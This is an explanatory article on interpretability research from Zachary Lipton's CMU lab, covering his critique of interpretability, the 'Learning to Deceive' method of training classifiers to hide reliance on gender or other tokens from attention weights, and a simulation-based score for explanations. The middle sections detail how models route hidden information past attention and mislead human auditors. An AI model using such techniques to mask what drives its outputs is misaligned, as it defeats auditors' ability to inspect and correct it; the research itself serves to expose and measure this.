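# Manipulable and measurable model explanations: research from Zachary Lipton's ACMI Lab

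## Lipton's 2016 critique of interpretability

A model explanation is information that helps a person see why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. It may be a sentence, a chart, a set of similar cases or a passage with some words highlighted. Hospitals, lenders and courts now use predictive models whose workings even the developers cannot follow, and researchers have proposed many ways of explaining them. Zachary Lipton and his collaborators at Carnegie Mellon University have worked on the harder questions of whether these explanations are accurate and whether they help anyone.

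Lipton directs the university's Approximately Correct Machine Intelligence (ACMI) Lab, which also studies robust learning algorithms and clinical prediction. Danish Pruthi, then a doctoral student co-advised by Lipton and Graham Neubig, led the lab's two main papers on explanations. He now teaches at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. The ideas behind both papers go back to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), an essay Lipton wrote at the University of California, San Diego.

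### Classifiers, attention and attributions

A text classifier is a program that assigns a passage of text one label from a fixed list. Developers give a learning algorithm many passages with their correct labels instead of writing the classifier's rules by hand. The algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until the model's outputs mostly match those labels. This is supervised learning, the setting of Lipton's essay. One classifier in the lab's later work labels the subject of a short professional biography as a physician or a surgeon.

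The software first splits the passage into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. Many classifiers then combine the vectors by a step called attention. The model computes a weight α between 0 and 1 for every token, with all the weights summing to one, and forms the weighted sum

c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

where h₁ is the vector for the first token, and so on. The last layer of the model computes the label from c. If a three-token input receives attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it is tempting to conclude that the first word mattered most. Many researchers have drawn that conclusion, on what Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, call a "loose intuition".

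Attention weights used this way are a kind of attribution, or saliency explanation, which marks or scores the input words considered important to a prediction. Other methods compute attributions from outside the model. LIME alters the input many times, records the classifier's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes a case where LIME revealed that a classifier was using snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. Lipton and Chai explain in the course slides *"Interpretable" Machine Learning* that integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline, such as a black image, and divides the difference between the model's outputs for the two among the input's features.

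The lab's experiments repeatedly use two types of neural network. A BiLSTM processes a text in both directions, one token at a time. BERT, a larger pretrained network, processes all the tokens at once through many layers of attention. In both, the vector for one token usually carries information from its neighbors, so a low attention weight on a word does not show that the word had no effect on the output.

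An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what drove the model's prediction, and plausible if it looks convincing to people. Pruthi and colleagues print a biography that begins "Ms. X practices medicine in Memphis", which a classifier labels "physician". An explanation that highlights "practices medicine" but not "Ms." would seem sensible to most readers. But more than 80 percent of the surgeons in the data are men, and if the classifier relied on "Ms.", that explanation is plausible but unfaithful. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for fake-review detection, warns of the opposite failure, "model-faithful rationales that no one can use".

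### Why people ask for interpretability

Lipton first wrote about interpretability in a 2015 KDnuggets post, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, which challenged the popular claim that simple statistical models such as logistic regression are interpretable while neural networks are black boxes. In his 2016 essay, he made the broader complaint that many papers called a model interpretable but few defined the word. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims that used it had a "quasi-scientific character". After reviewing the literature, he concluded that the term was ill-defined and that papers were using it for several different ideas.

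*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) still finds no agreed definition of interpretability and quotes Lipton on this point. Researchers continue to propose definitions. For example, *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) defines interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

Lipton then asked why people want interpretability. The usual scores for a classifier are computed from only its predictions and the correct labels, so anyone who also asks for an interpretation must care about something those scores leave out. Often this is hard to write as a formula. A hiring algorithm, for example, should serve productivity, ethics and the law, but nobody knows how to optimize ethics directly. Lipton sorted the aims he found into trust, causality, transferability, informativeness and fairness.

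Trust is the hardest of these to define. If it means confidence that a model is accurate, a good test score is enough and interpretation adds nothing. It could also mean willingness to hand over control, in which case it matters which cases the model gets wrong. Handing over control does no harm if the model errs only where people also err, but a model that fails on cases people find easy still needs supervision.

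Causality matters because scientists hope that a model's associations will suggest hypotheses about the world, although an unobserved cause may lie behind any of them. Transferability is whether a model will keep working when conditions change. Lipton's example is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had then used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have received less treatment and the prediction would have become false.

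A model can also be informative. A diagnostic system that shows a doctor similar past cases may help even if it reveals nothing about its own workings. Fairness requires more, because accuracy cannot show whether a prediction of reoffending discriminates by race. The European Union had also promised people, in new rules, an explanation of automated decisions and a chance to contest them. Lipton inferred that a useful explanation would have to make claims that a person could prove false, and that there would have to be some way to change the decision afterwards. He found little published work on contesting decisions. The two aims can require different explanations, since a list of similar cases might satisfy the doctor but give a rejected loan applicant nothing to dispute.

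### Transparency, post-hoc explanation and linear models

The essay divides the methods on offer into two families. Transparency means understanding how the model works, and Lipton distinguishes three levels of it:

- *Simulatability* applies to the whole model. A person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- *Decomposability* applies to the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
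- *Algorithmic transparency* applies to training. For example, one can prove that the learning algorithm will converge to a unique solution.

Post-hoc explanation draws further information from a trained model without necessarily showing how the model works. Lipton includes in this category written explanations, visualizations, attributions for single predictions, and examples that the model treats as similar. People also explain their decisions this way. They give reasons even though nobody can step through the calculations in their brains, and the process that produces the reasons may be separate from the one that produced the decision.

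With these distinctions in place, Lipton returned to the claim about linear models. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ

Linear models have algorithmic transparency, which deep networks lack. With thousands of inputs, though, they lose simulatability, and a compact neural network may be easier to work through. They also often need heavily engineered inputs to match a deep network's accuracy, which makes them less decomposable because those inputs may be hard to interpret. Weights can be misleading even when the inputs are familiar. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

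Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, defends linear models against this argument. Räz distinguishes understanding a model, which means grasping the function it computes, from using the model to understand the world. As functions, linear models are distinctive because the same change in an input produces the same change in the output, whatever the starting values. Having many inputs makes them harder to grasp, but that is true of every kind of model. Räz accepts that unstable weights and engineered inputs are problems, but replies that they concern how the model relates to the world.

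The defense works if both models receive the same inputs. But Lipton was comparing models of similar accuracy, and a linear model often needs the engineered inputs to reach that accuracy. He had also drawn a similar distinction himself in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), a follow-up written at Carnegie Mellon. There he called a linear model interpretable in the sense that it is simple, but "decidedly not" in the sense of explaining what dynamics in the world it depends on. Räz also concedes the larger point. Even a minimal notion of interpretability, limited to the function a model computes, differs between linear models and decision trees.

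### Plausible explanations that mislead

Two short passages near the end of the essay matter most for the lab's later work. In section 4.4, Lipton warned against embracing post-hoc explanations, "especially when optimized to placate subjective demands". A designer who does this might, deliberately or not, produce an algorithm that presents "misleading but plausible explanations".

This could happen without bad intent. Suppose a developer tries ten explanation methods on one classifier and keeps the one that users rate highest. That procedure doesn't test whether the explanations match what drove the classifier's predictions, and users will tend to prefer methods that highlight the words they would have chosen themselves. Lipton cited a similar system, in which one model chose actions in a game and the designers trained a second model to produce the kind of commentary that human players had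 given. The commentary could sound right even if it didn't describe the first model's choices.

Lipton and Chai point to the same habit in work on SHAP, a popular attribution method that uses a game theory rule for dividing credit. Its creators reported that its scores agreed with human explanations more closely than those of other methods. Lipton and Chai call this confirmation bias. Agreement with people is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but it is evidence of faithfulness only if the model uses the same reasons people would.

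Lipton drew a comparison with college admissions and hiring. He wrote that journalists and social scientists had shown that decisions attributed to virtues such as "leadership" or "originality" often disguise racial or gender discrimination. When an admissions officer cites leadership, the reason sounds respectable and an outsider can hardly check it. Lipton feared that developers eager to win acceptance for machine learning would reproduce this behavior "at scale".

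The essay makes the danger believable by analogy, but it contains no experiment showing that anyone could build such a model or how hard that would be. *Learning to Deceive* later demonstrated it for attention weights. In the 2017 follow-up, Lipton granted that people may lie or explain themselves incompletely, but said that dismissing their explanations altogether "tramples on common sense". The distinction in his phrase "deliberately or not" reappears in Tekkesinoglu's *When Explanations Deceive* (2026), which bases its classification of misleading explanations on whether the deception is intentional.

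### Evidence that an explanation does its job

In Section 4.2, Lipton argues that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should say in which sense. They can show directly that a model has a form of transparency, but for a post-hoc explanation they should "fix a clear objective and demonstrate evidence" that the explanation achieves it.

Few authors had done so. Lipton made the point more sharply in the version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2018, where he wrote that researchers had "dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by asking people which explanations they preferred. One of his examples was LIME, whose output depends on settings the user must choose, such as how to divide an image into regions. Without a defined objective, nobody can say which settings are right.

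An author could meet the demand in section 4.2 by naming user satisfaction as the objective and showing that users are satisfied, yet still do exactly what section 4.4 warns against. So it matters who picks the objective and why. Lipton took up that question in 2017, complaining that researchers kept invoking doctors who would not accept unexplained predictions but seldom asked the doctors what they wanted. He added that some wishes are beyond any explanation method. For example, if a loan applicant wants the decision-maker to understand what a loan is, no explanation can give a supervised model that understanding.

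Lipton told *Fortune* that "most of today's explainable A.I. is nonsense", a remark quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's profile of him. He told the magazine that many radiologists had asked him for help with a supposedly explainable system whose explanations made no sense or were irrelevant to what a radiologist wants to know about an image.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) shows one way to meet the demand. It presents a method for estimating how much an explanation could add to what people already know when they make a particular decision. The paper applies this method to two earlier studies in which an AI system assisted people. When people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews, explanations could add a good deal, and all three types tested improved people's decisions. When people judged whether a text was positive or negative, most types could add almost nothing to what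 they saw for themselves. According to the paper, the method would have predicted the explanations' failure in that second task before anyone ran the study.

The lab's *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) opens with Lipton's complaint that the aims of explanations "often go unstated". It scores an explanation by how much it helps a second model learn to predict the outputs of the model being explained.

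Lipton now teaches the essay and the two papers together. He and Chai list all three in the short reading list at the end of their slides, though they do not describe the papers as a planned answer to the essay. They also give *Learning to Deceive* its own slide, which they end by asking what is special about an ordinary model's original attention weights if training can manipulate them.

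## Training models to hide what they rely on, 2019 to 2020

In 2019, researchers were arguing about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if the weights do explain them, the weights should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and moving the attention to other words should change the prediction.

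In the first test, they deleted each word in turn, ranked the words by how much the output changed, and compared this ranking with the ranking by attention. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, the average for BiLSTM models on film reviews was about 0.3. In the second test, they searched, one input at a time, for attention weights that were very different from a trained model's own but left its output almost unchanged, and they often found them. In one negative review, the original weights picked out "waste", but the model gave the same score when they moved the attention to "was". Medical records of diabetic patients were an exception, probably because a few words settle the diagnosis.

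Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also altered models after training. They set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the predicted label changed. In recurrent models that attended to whole sentences, the label stayed the same in more than 80 percent of cases. They concluded that attention only "noisily predicts" importance. They suspected recurrent encoders were partly responsible, because these spread a word's information over its neighbors before the model applies attention. In models without such an encoder, they had to remove far fewer words to change the label.

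Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately from the model that computes them, without showing that any model would produce the new weights. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so it is unsurprising that many different weightings give the same single-number output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also denied that finding a second explanation makes the first one false.

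They then trained a complete model to match an ordinary model's outputs while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. This worked, though these adversarial weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's substitutes had. To test how informative each set of weights was, they froze the weights and used them to guide a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 score (which balances false alarms against misses) of 0.905 with ordinary weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with adversarial weights. Ordinary weights also outperformed adversarial ones on two of the other three datasets. So ordinary attention carries information about which words matter, at least in these classifiers.

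The two sides were partly using different definitions. All three papers cite Lipton's 2016 essay, and Lipton commented on an early draft of Jain and Wallace's paper. In his terms, Wiegreffe and Pinter treat attention as a view into one part of a model, but read Jain and Wallace as asking for an understanding of the whole model. The choice of task also matters. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) reports that text classifiers do about as well with equal attention weights as with learned ones, so classification results may not carry over to tasks such as translation.

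### A penalty on attention

Pruthi and colleagues also objected to the studies that altered finished models. The model never produces the substitute weights, so nobody would have relied on them as explanations. The lab instead changed the training so that the finished model computes the misleading weights itself. Its method moves attention away from a chosen list of impermissible tokens, such as gender pronouns, and leaves the model free to attend to everything else. Wiegreffe and Pinter developed an adversary in parallel that can move attention anywhere, as long as it is far from the original. The lab's paper appeared at the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting in July 2020.

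A model learns by minimizing a loss L, a number that is high when its predictions are wrong. The lab adds a penalty R:

L′ = L + R, where R = −λ log(1 − αᵀm)

Here α is the list of attention weights for one input, and m is a list of the same length with a 1 for each impermissible token and a 0 for every other. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives αᵀm, the total attention on the impermissible tokens. The other tokens receive 1 − αᵀm. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 removes it.

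After ordinary training, the lab's simplest occupation classifier placed an average of 51.4 percent of its attention on gender words. An input with that share has a penalty R of −λ log(0.486), or about 0.72λ. Training with λ = 1 reduced the average share to 1.3 percent, at which the penalty is about 0.01λ. The formula does not measure whether the model uses the words. Training can lower R by making the model ignore them or by routing their information around the attention weights. When the words are useful, only the rerouting also keeps the task loss L low.

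BERT has 12 sets of attention weights in each layer, called heads. The lab's mean variant averages the penalty over the heads:

R = −(λ/|H|) Σₕ log(1 − αₕᵀm)

where |H| is the number of heads and αₕ holds the weights of head h. An auditor might look at the heads one by one, though, and find a single head that gives the model away. The maximum variant therefore penalizes only the head with the most attention on impermissible tokens:

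R = −λ minₕ log(1 − αₕᵀm)

### Accuracy with and without the hidden words

To show that a model still uses the words it appears to ignore, the lab needed tasks in which those words matter. It used four:

- Occupation: label a biography as a physician's or a surgeon's. The impermissible tokens are gender words. The lab kept only a tenth of the biographies of female surgeons and of male physicians, which made gender a stronger clue to the label.
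- Gender identification: label a Wikipedia biography as female or male. The lab assigned the correct labels from the pronouns alone, so a model that reads the pronouns can be right every time.
- Sentiment: judge a film review followed by an unrelated opening sentence from Wikipedia. The whole review is impermissible.
- Reference letters: predict whether a graduate program accepted the applicant. The impermissible tokens are the rank and percentile at the end of the letter.

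The lab also trained each model with the impermissible tokens deleted or anonymized. If a penalized model is more accurate than this version, it must be using information from those tokens. The table gives Pruthi and colleagues' results in percent, using the mean variant for BERT. The embedding model applies attention directly to separate word vectors.

| Task | Model | Accuracy, words removed | Accuracy, no penalty | Attention mass, no penalty | Accuracy, λ = 1 | Attention mass, λ = 1 |
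|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Embedding | 93.8 | 96.3 | 51.4 | 96.2 | 1.3 |
| | BiLSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.7 | under 0.01 |
| | BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 | 13.9 | 97.2 | under 0.001 |
| Gender | Embedding | 66.8 | 100 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 0.8 |
| | BiLSTM | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | under 0.000001 |
| | BERT | 72.8 | 100 | 80.8 | 99.9 | under 0.001 |
| Sentiment | Embedding | 48.9 | 70.7 | 48.4 | 48.4 | 8.7 |
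| | BiLSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 61.0 | 0.07 |
| | BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 | 59.0 | 90.6 | under 0.001 |
| Letters | Embedding | 74.2 | 77.5 | 2.3 | 76.9 | 0.1 |
| | BiLSTM | 74.7 | 77.5 | 4.9 | 74.2 | under 0.01 |
| | BERT | 68.2 | 74.7 | 2.6 | 75.2 | under 0.01 |

On occupation prediction, the penalty almost eliminates BERT's attention to gender words without reducing accuracy. The evidence that BERT still uses those words is that its accuracy is 97.2 percent with them and 95.0 percent when they are removed, a difference of about 110 of the 5,037 test biographies. On gender identification the gap is 27 points, which is much stronger evidence.

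The penalty did not always work. On sentiment, the embedding model's accuracy fell to chance and the BiLSTM's dropped 16 points, which the lab attributed to the models having too few parameters. The BiLSTM for reference letters is another doubtful case, although Pruthi and colleagues call sentiment the only outlier. With λ = 1, its accuracy was 74.2 percent, slightly below its accuracy without the rank and percentile, so nothing suggests that it was still using them.

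The lab also tested models that produce a sequence of words. In translation from English to German, the impermissible token for each German word was the English word it translates. Without a penalty, the model put 20.6 percent of its attention mass on impermissible tokens and scored 24.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. With λ = 0.1, attention mass fell to 7.0 percent and BLEU to 23.7. With λ = 1, attention mass fell to 1.1 percent and BLEU to 20.6. Hiding the alignment almost completely therefore noticeably lowered BLEU, though the model still did better than one with equal attention weights, which scored 18.5. On an artificial task, reversing a sequence, the penalty cut attention mass from 94.1 to 0.01 percent and accuracy only from 100 to 99.8 percent.

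Habacker, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations*, repeated these experiments at the University of Amsterdam for the journal *ReScience C*. They ran each one with five random starting points and wrote their own version of the BERT classifier. They could not repeat the experiment on reference letters because the lab withheld the letters for privacy reasons. On the other tasks, they confirmed the main finding that training can remove most of the attention with little loss of accuracy.

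Some of their results weaken the evidence of reliance. Without pronouns, their BERT model identified gender with 82.3 percent accuracy, compared with the lab's 72.8 percent, which narrows the gap to about 18 points, though that is still large. On occupation, the gap shrank to about 1.5 points.

They also tested the lab's explanation for the sentiment results by making the word vectors two and four times as long, but accuracy still dropped under the penalty. They suggested instead that the model has no other useful words to rely on, because every word of the review is impermissible. In the occupation task, a model can use first names such as "Mark" in place of pronouns, because names were not on the impermissible list. But BERT kept its accuracy on sentiment in the lab's experiments, so a lack of substitute words cannot be the whole reason. When they trained BERT themselves, it lost 5 to 6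 points on sentiment with λ = 1, possibly because of small differences in training settings.

### How the information gets through

The lab found two workarounds by setting the attention on pronouns to exactly zero in penalized gender classifiers. This removes whatever the pronouns' own vectors still contribute to the weighted sum.

The BiLSTM still classified more than 99 percent of biographies correctly. Its recurrent connections had already copied the information into the vectors of nearby words. Serrano and Smith had suspected that ordinary recurrent models do the same. Someone who sees high attention on "practices" in such a model cannot tell whether the model is using that word or the "she" beside it.

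The embedding model has no such connections, and its accuracy fell to about 50 percent, or chance. The model had been relying on the small weights that remained. Each word contributes its weight times its vector, and the vectors for the pronouns had grown much longer during training. A weight of 0.01 on a vector 50 times as long contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on the original vector. Checking the vectors' lengths along with the weights could have revealed this.

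How BERT obtained information about gender is less clear. The lab blocked attention between the impermissible tokens and the rest of the text, but BERT computes the label from a special token at the start of each input, and that token could attend to everything. Habacker and colleagues asked about the details and learned that the penalty covered only the last of BERT's 12 layers. Information about gender could therefore have reached the special token through the earlier layers. An auditor who inspected those layers might have noticed this.

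The starting point of training also affected where the penalized sequence models put their attention. Some attended one or two positions away from the correct word, while others put all their attention on the first position. An auditor who learned to recognize one of these patterns could still miss the other.

### What three readers concluded

The lab then checked whether the altered weights would mislead people. Three graduate students who knew nothing about the research read biographies with words highlighted according to attention. They saw 50 examples from each of three BiLSTM models: an ordinary model, one trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, and one trained with the lab's penalty. All three models were about 96 percent accurate and used gender in their predictions.

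For each example, the students said whether they thought gender had influenced the prediction. They answered yes for 66 percent of the ordinary model's predictions and none of those from the other two. After each set, they rated from 1 to 4 how much the highlighted words determined the predictions. The ordinary model averaged 3.00, the lab's 2.67 and Wiegreffe and Pinter's 1.00. Wiegreffe and Pinter's model usually put all its attention on one uninformative word, which made its explanations hard to believe.

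The fall from 66 percent to zero is too large to be noise in these students' answers, which agreed almost perfectly. It also has an obvious cause, since the penalty had removed the highlighting from the gender words. But the students chose the answer that they had "no reason to suspect" an influence, which is weaker than believing there was none. The trust ratings are even weaker evidence. Each student gave one rating per model, so the averages of 3.00 and 2.67 come from totals of 9 and 8, a difference of one point.

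The study shows that the method can mislead a reader who has only the highlighted text. With only three students, it cannot show how often the method would mislead regulators, or whether an experienced auditor would ask for a different test. Habacker and colleagues chose not to repeat the study because they thought such a small sample added nothing to the results.

### Attention in ordinary models

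A skeptic could reply that we can learn little about untampered models from one trained to mislead. The lab's own data partly support this. The ordinary BiLSTM relied on gender words and put half its attention on them, and the students noticed. Ordinary attention also did well in Wiegreffe and Pinter's frozen-weight tests and ranked high as a teaching aid in the lab's next paper.

Pruthi and colleagues answer in their introduction that any insight from ordinary weights depends on knowing the objective used in training. This is a strong answer for audits, because an outsider who receives a finished model and its attention weights cannot tell from the weights alone whether the developer added a penalty, and a developer with something to hide has a motive to add one. The skeptic's case is stronger when someone is debugging their own model, because they know how they trained it.

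The paper's penalty deliberately produces the kind of explanation that Lipton warned about in section 4.4 of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, though the paper does not cite it. A developer who wanted a model to stop using gender might add the same penalty in good faith and see the drop in attention as proof that it had worked.

Later research answers the skeptic more directly by showing that a token's attention can differ from its influence even without a training penalty. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98 percent of heads, even though it carries little information. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the vector at that position is typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head. The short vector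 cancels much of the large attention weight, which is the reverse of the embedding model's workaround.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised small language models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24 percent. They expected this to improve predictions but found no effect in two models, signs of harm in a third and mixed results that roughly canceled out in a fourth. The evidence is limited because they ran the LLaMA models with only two random seeds and confirmed the shift in attention only at short distances.

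Attention can still be useful if someone first checks it against the effects of removing text. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) found that averaging the weights over all heads gave poor attributions for some language models. They then hid random parts of the input, measured how the probability of the model's response changed, and learned how much to rely on each head to predict those changes. They could then attribute responses to new inputs from the attention weights alone, about as accurately as methods that repeat the removals for every input. But the scores still come from attention, so the method would probably miss a word if training had pushed its attention weight close to zero in every head.

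*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies the same kind of check to newer methods. It counts an attribution as faithful only if the scores predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model, using kinds of changes that were included in its training.

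## Scoring explanations by how well they teach, 2020 to 2022

Attribution methods disagree even about models that nobody has tampered with. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2022) applied seven of them to one sentiment classifier and compared the top 10 percent of words each method picked. Most pairs of methods shared between 10 and 30 percent of these words, while random picks would share 10 percent. LIME and DeepLIFT shared 11 percent. The closest pair, integrated gradients and layer conductance, shared 49 percent.

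Someone who sees seven different highlightings of the same review needs a way to choose among them, and Lipton's lab developed one with researchers at Google. Pruthi posted the first version of their paper in December 2020, and *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* published it in 2022.

The paper builds on the existing idea that a good explanation should help its recipient predict the model's output. Earlier tests based on this idea showed the recipient the explanation along with the input, which left them open to label leakage. Pruthi and colleagues illustrate this with a game that Treviso and Martins designed in 2020, in which one model explains and another guesses the output. The explainer could learn to highlight a period in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. The guesser would then always be right without learning anything about the classifier's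 reasons.

Hase and colleagues had tried to correct for leakage in the same year. They separated the explanations that give away the output from those that do not, measured how much each group helped, and averaged the results. But if every explanation leaks, the second group is empty and the score is undefined. If all but one leak, a single example determines half the score. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) repeats this objection, although its experiments use the score.

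### Predicting an admissions committee

Pruthi and colleagues illustrate their alternative with graduate admissions. The teacher is a committee that accepts or rejects applications, and the student is a prospective applicant who studies past applications and their outcomes to predict future decisions. If the committee also gives an informative explanation for each past decision, an applicant who has read the explanations should predict new decisions better than one who has not. A stock phrase such as "We received far too many applications" would not help.

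The measure of success is simulation accuracy, the share of unseen inputs on which the student gives the same output as the teacher:

A(S, T) = E[ 1{ f_S(x) = f_T(x) } ]

Here f_S(x) and f_T(x) are the student's and the teacher's outputs for input x. The term in braces counts 1 when they match and 0 when they differ, and E takes the average over the test inputs. The correct labels play no part. If the teacher calls a glowing review negative, the student has to do the same. The value of a set of explanations is the student's gain from them:

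value = A(student trained with explanations, T) − A(student trained without, T)

The student sees explanations only during training, which is the main protection against leakage. If an explanation highlighted a comma to signal "negative", that signal would not help the student on a new review, which has no highlighting. During training, the signal would only repeat an output that the student already has.

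Lipton also used admissions in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* as an example of how respectable reasons can hide discrimination. If an admissions officer cited "leadership" but decided by race, the explanation would probably score low on this measure, because applicants who believed it would look for leadership in new files and often predict the wrong decision.

A teacher could still provide all its parameters as the "explanation", and the student could copy them and match every output. Pruthi and colleagues prevent this by allowing only formats that people can read, such as highlighted words, and by using students whose architecture differs from the teacher's.

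Students can be people or models, but the paper relies mainly on models because they can train on thousands of examples. Hase and Bansal had given human students only 16 or 32 examples each, and the differences they found between explanation methods were not statistically significant.

### Two ways to learn from highlighted words

A student model needs some procedure for using the highlights. The first one in the paper, attention regularization, adds a term to the student's training loss that lowers the divergence between its attention and the explanation:

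KL(α_exp ‖ α_student) = Σᵢ α_exp,ᵢ log(α_exp,ᵢ / α_student,ᵢ)

The explanation becomes a list of weights, α_exp, spread equally over the highlighted words and close to zero elsewhere. If a teacher highlights two words, each gets a weight of 0.5. If the student gives each of them 0.05 of its attention, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. If it gives each 0.4, the divergence falls to about 0.22. The lab uses a training penalty here to draw attention to the highlighted words, having used one in *Learning to Deceive* to move attention away from chosen words.

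The second procedure, multitask learning, does not need attention. The student learns to predict both the teacher's output and which words the explanation highlights, using mostly the same parameters for both jobs:

L = −Σᵢ [ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + log p(eᵢ | xᵢ) ]

where yᵢ is the teacher's output for example i and eᵢ is its highlighting. If finding the highlighted words requires the same knowledge as predicting the output, practice at one should improve the other.

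### A check with human teachers

Before comparing methods, Pruthi and colleagues checked that students could learn from explanations that ought to be good. They used film reviews in which people had marked the passages that would encourage or discourage a viewer. With 600 reviews, a BERT student's accuracy was 75.5 percent without the markings and 81.5 percent when it learned from them through attention regularization, slightly above the 81.1 percent reached with 1,200 reviews and no markings. Multitask learning did not help with 600 reviews but added 1.4 points with 1,200.

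Pruthi and colleagues then removed a growing share of the human markings at random. The student's performance fell as they removed more, with a correlation of −0.72. The score therefore responds to missing highlights, but this is a mild test because an explanation can also highlight the wrong words. They call it a simple notion of quality.

### Seven attribution methods compared

The main experiment used a BERT classifier as the teacher. It labeled film reviews from IMDb as positive or negative with 93.5 percent accuracy. Each method highlighted the 10 percent of words it scored highest, so every student received the same quantity of highlighting. Besides attention, LIME and integrated gradients, the paper tested four methods:

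- Gradient norm measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's vector.
- Gradient × input multiplies that response by the vector itself.
- DeepLIFT compares the model's internal values with those for a reference input.
- Layer conductance computes importance scores for units inside the network, here in the teacher's first layer, and combines them into scores for words.

Of the two controls, one highlighted random words. The other, the trivial explanation, highlighted the first tenth of a review if the teacher classified it as positive and the second tenth if negative, so the highlight's position fully reveals the teacher's output.

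The table gives simulation accuracy in percent for some of the students, with the number of training examples in each heading.

| Explanation | BERT-base, attention regularization, 1,000 | BERT-base, multitask, 4,000 | BiLSTM without attention, multitask, 4,000 | BiLSTM without attention, multitask, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 93.6 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Random | 90.6 | 94.1 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
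| Trivial | 82.8 | 93.4 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 94.0 | 77.1 | 87.1 |
| Gradient norm | 91.6 | 94.3 | 77.3 | 86.9 |
| Gradient × input | 91.7 | 94.4 | 77.0 | 85.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 92.0 | 92.0 | 74.8 | 86.1 |
| Layer conductance | 92.3 | 94.1 | 79.5 | 87.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 94.5 | 78.8 | 87.3 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 96.0 | 78.1 | 88.3 |

In the first column, a student with no explanations matches the teacher on 91.5 percent of reviews. Attention raises this to 93.9 percent, so its value is 2.4 points. The unaided student disagreed with the teacher on 8.5 percent of reviews, and attention removed more than a quarter of those disagreements. LIME's value is −0.2 points, so its highlights didn't help. The trivial explanation would get a perfect score in Treviso and Martins's game, but its value here is −8.7 points, probably because it trained the student to concentrate on an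 arbitrary stretch of the review.

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that trivial explanations never beat the student without explanations, and that the score therefore resists this kind of gaming. The results in the third column do not fit that conclusion. For a BiLSTM student with 4,000 examples, the trivial explanation added 6.3 points, random highlighting added 4.7, and attention added 7.0. Random words cannot carry information about the teacher's reasons, so much of the gain in that column must have another source, perhaps because the second task steadies training. Attention's lead over random highlighting was only 2.3 points, and 1.9 with 8,000 examples. For multitask students, random highlighting is therefore a fairer baseline than no explanation.

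The score also worked for question answering, where the explanations linked phrases in the question to phrases in the passage. With 250 examples, the explanations raised a student's F1 score by 7.9 points, from 25.0 to 32.9, but with 16,000 examples the benefit disappeared.

### Whether attention has an unfair advantage

Attention ranked first with both BERT students under both learning procedures. A critic could object that the experiment's design produced this result, since attention regularization teaches a student through its attention, and a teacher's attention weights are the easiest thing for the student to copy.

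Pruthi and colleagues reply that attention also did well with the BiLSTM student that has no attention mechanism and can learn only through multitask training. This is a fair reply to the charge that attention's success is entirely an artifact, but layer conductance did slightly better with that student. Its average rank over the two training sizes was 1.5, compared with 2.0 for attention and 2.5 for integrated gradients.

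The paper's results for a BiLSTM student with attention are more direct evidence against the objection. Under attention regularization, where the supposed advantage should be greatest, layer conductance and integrated gradients both ranked above attention for this student. Attention had a clear lead with BERT students, and the teacher was also a BERT model, so the advantage may come partly from the resemblance between teacher and student. The sentiment experiments used only one teacher, so they cannot settle this.

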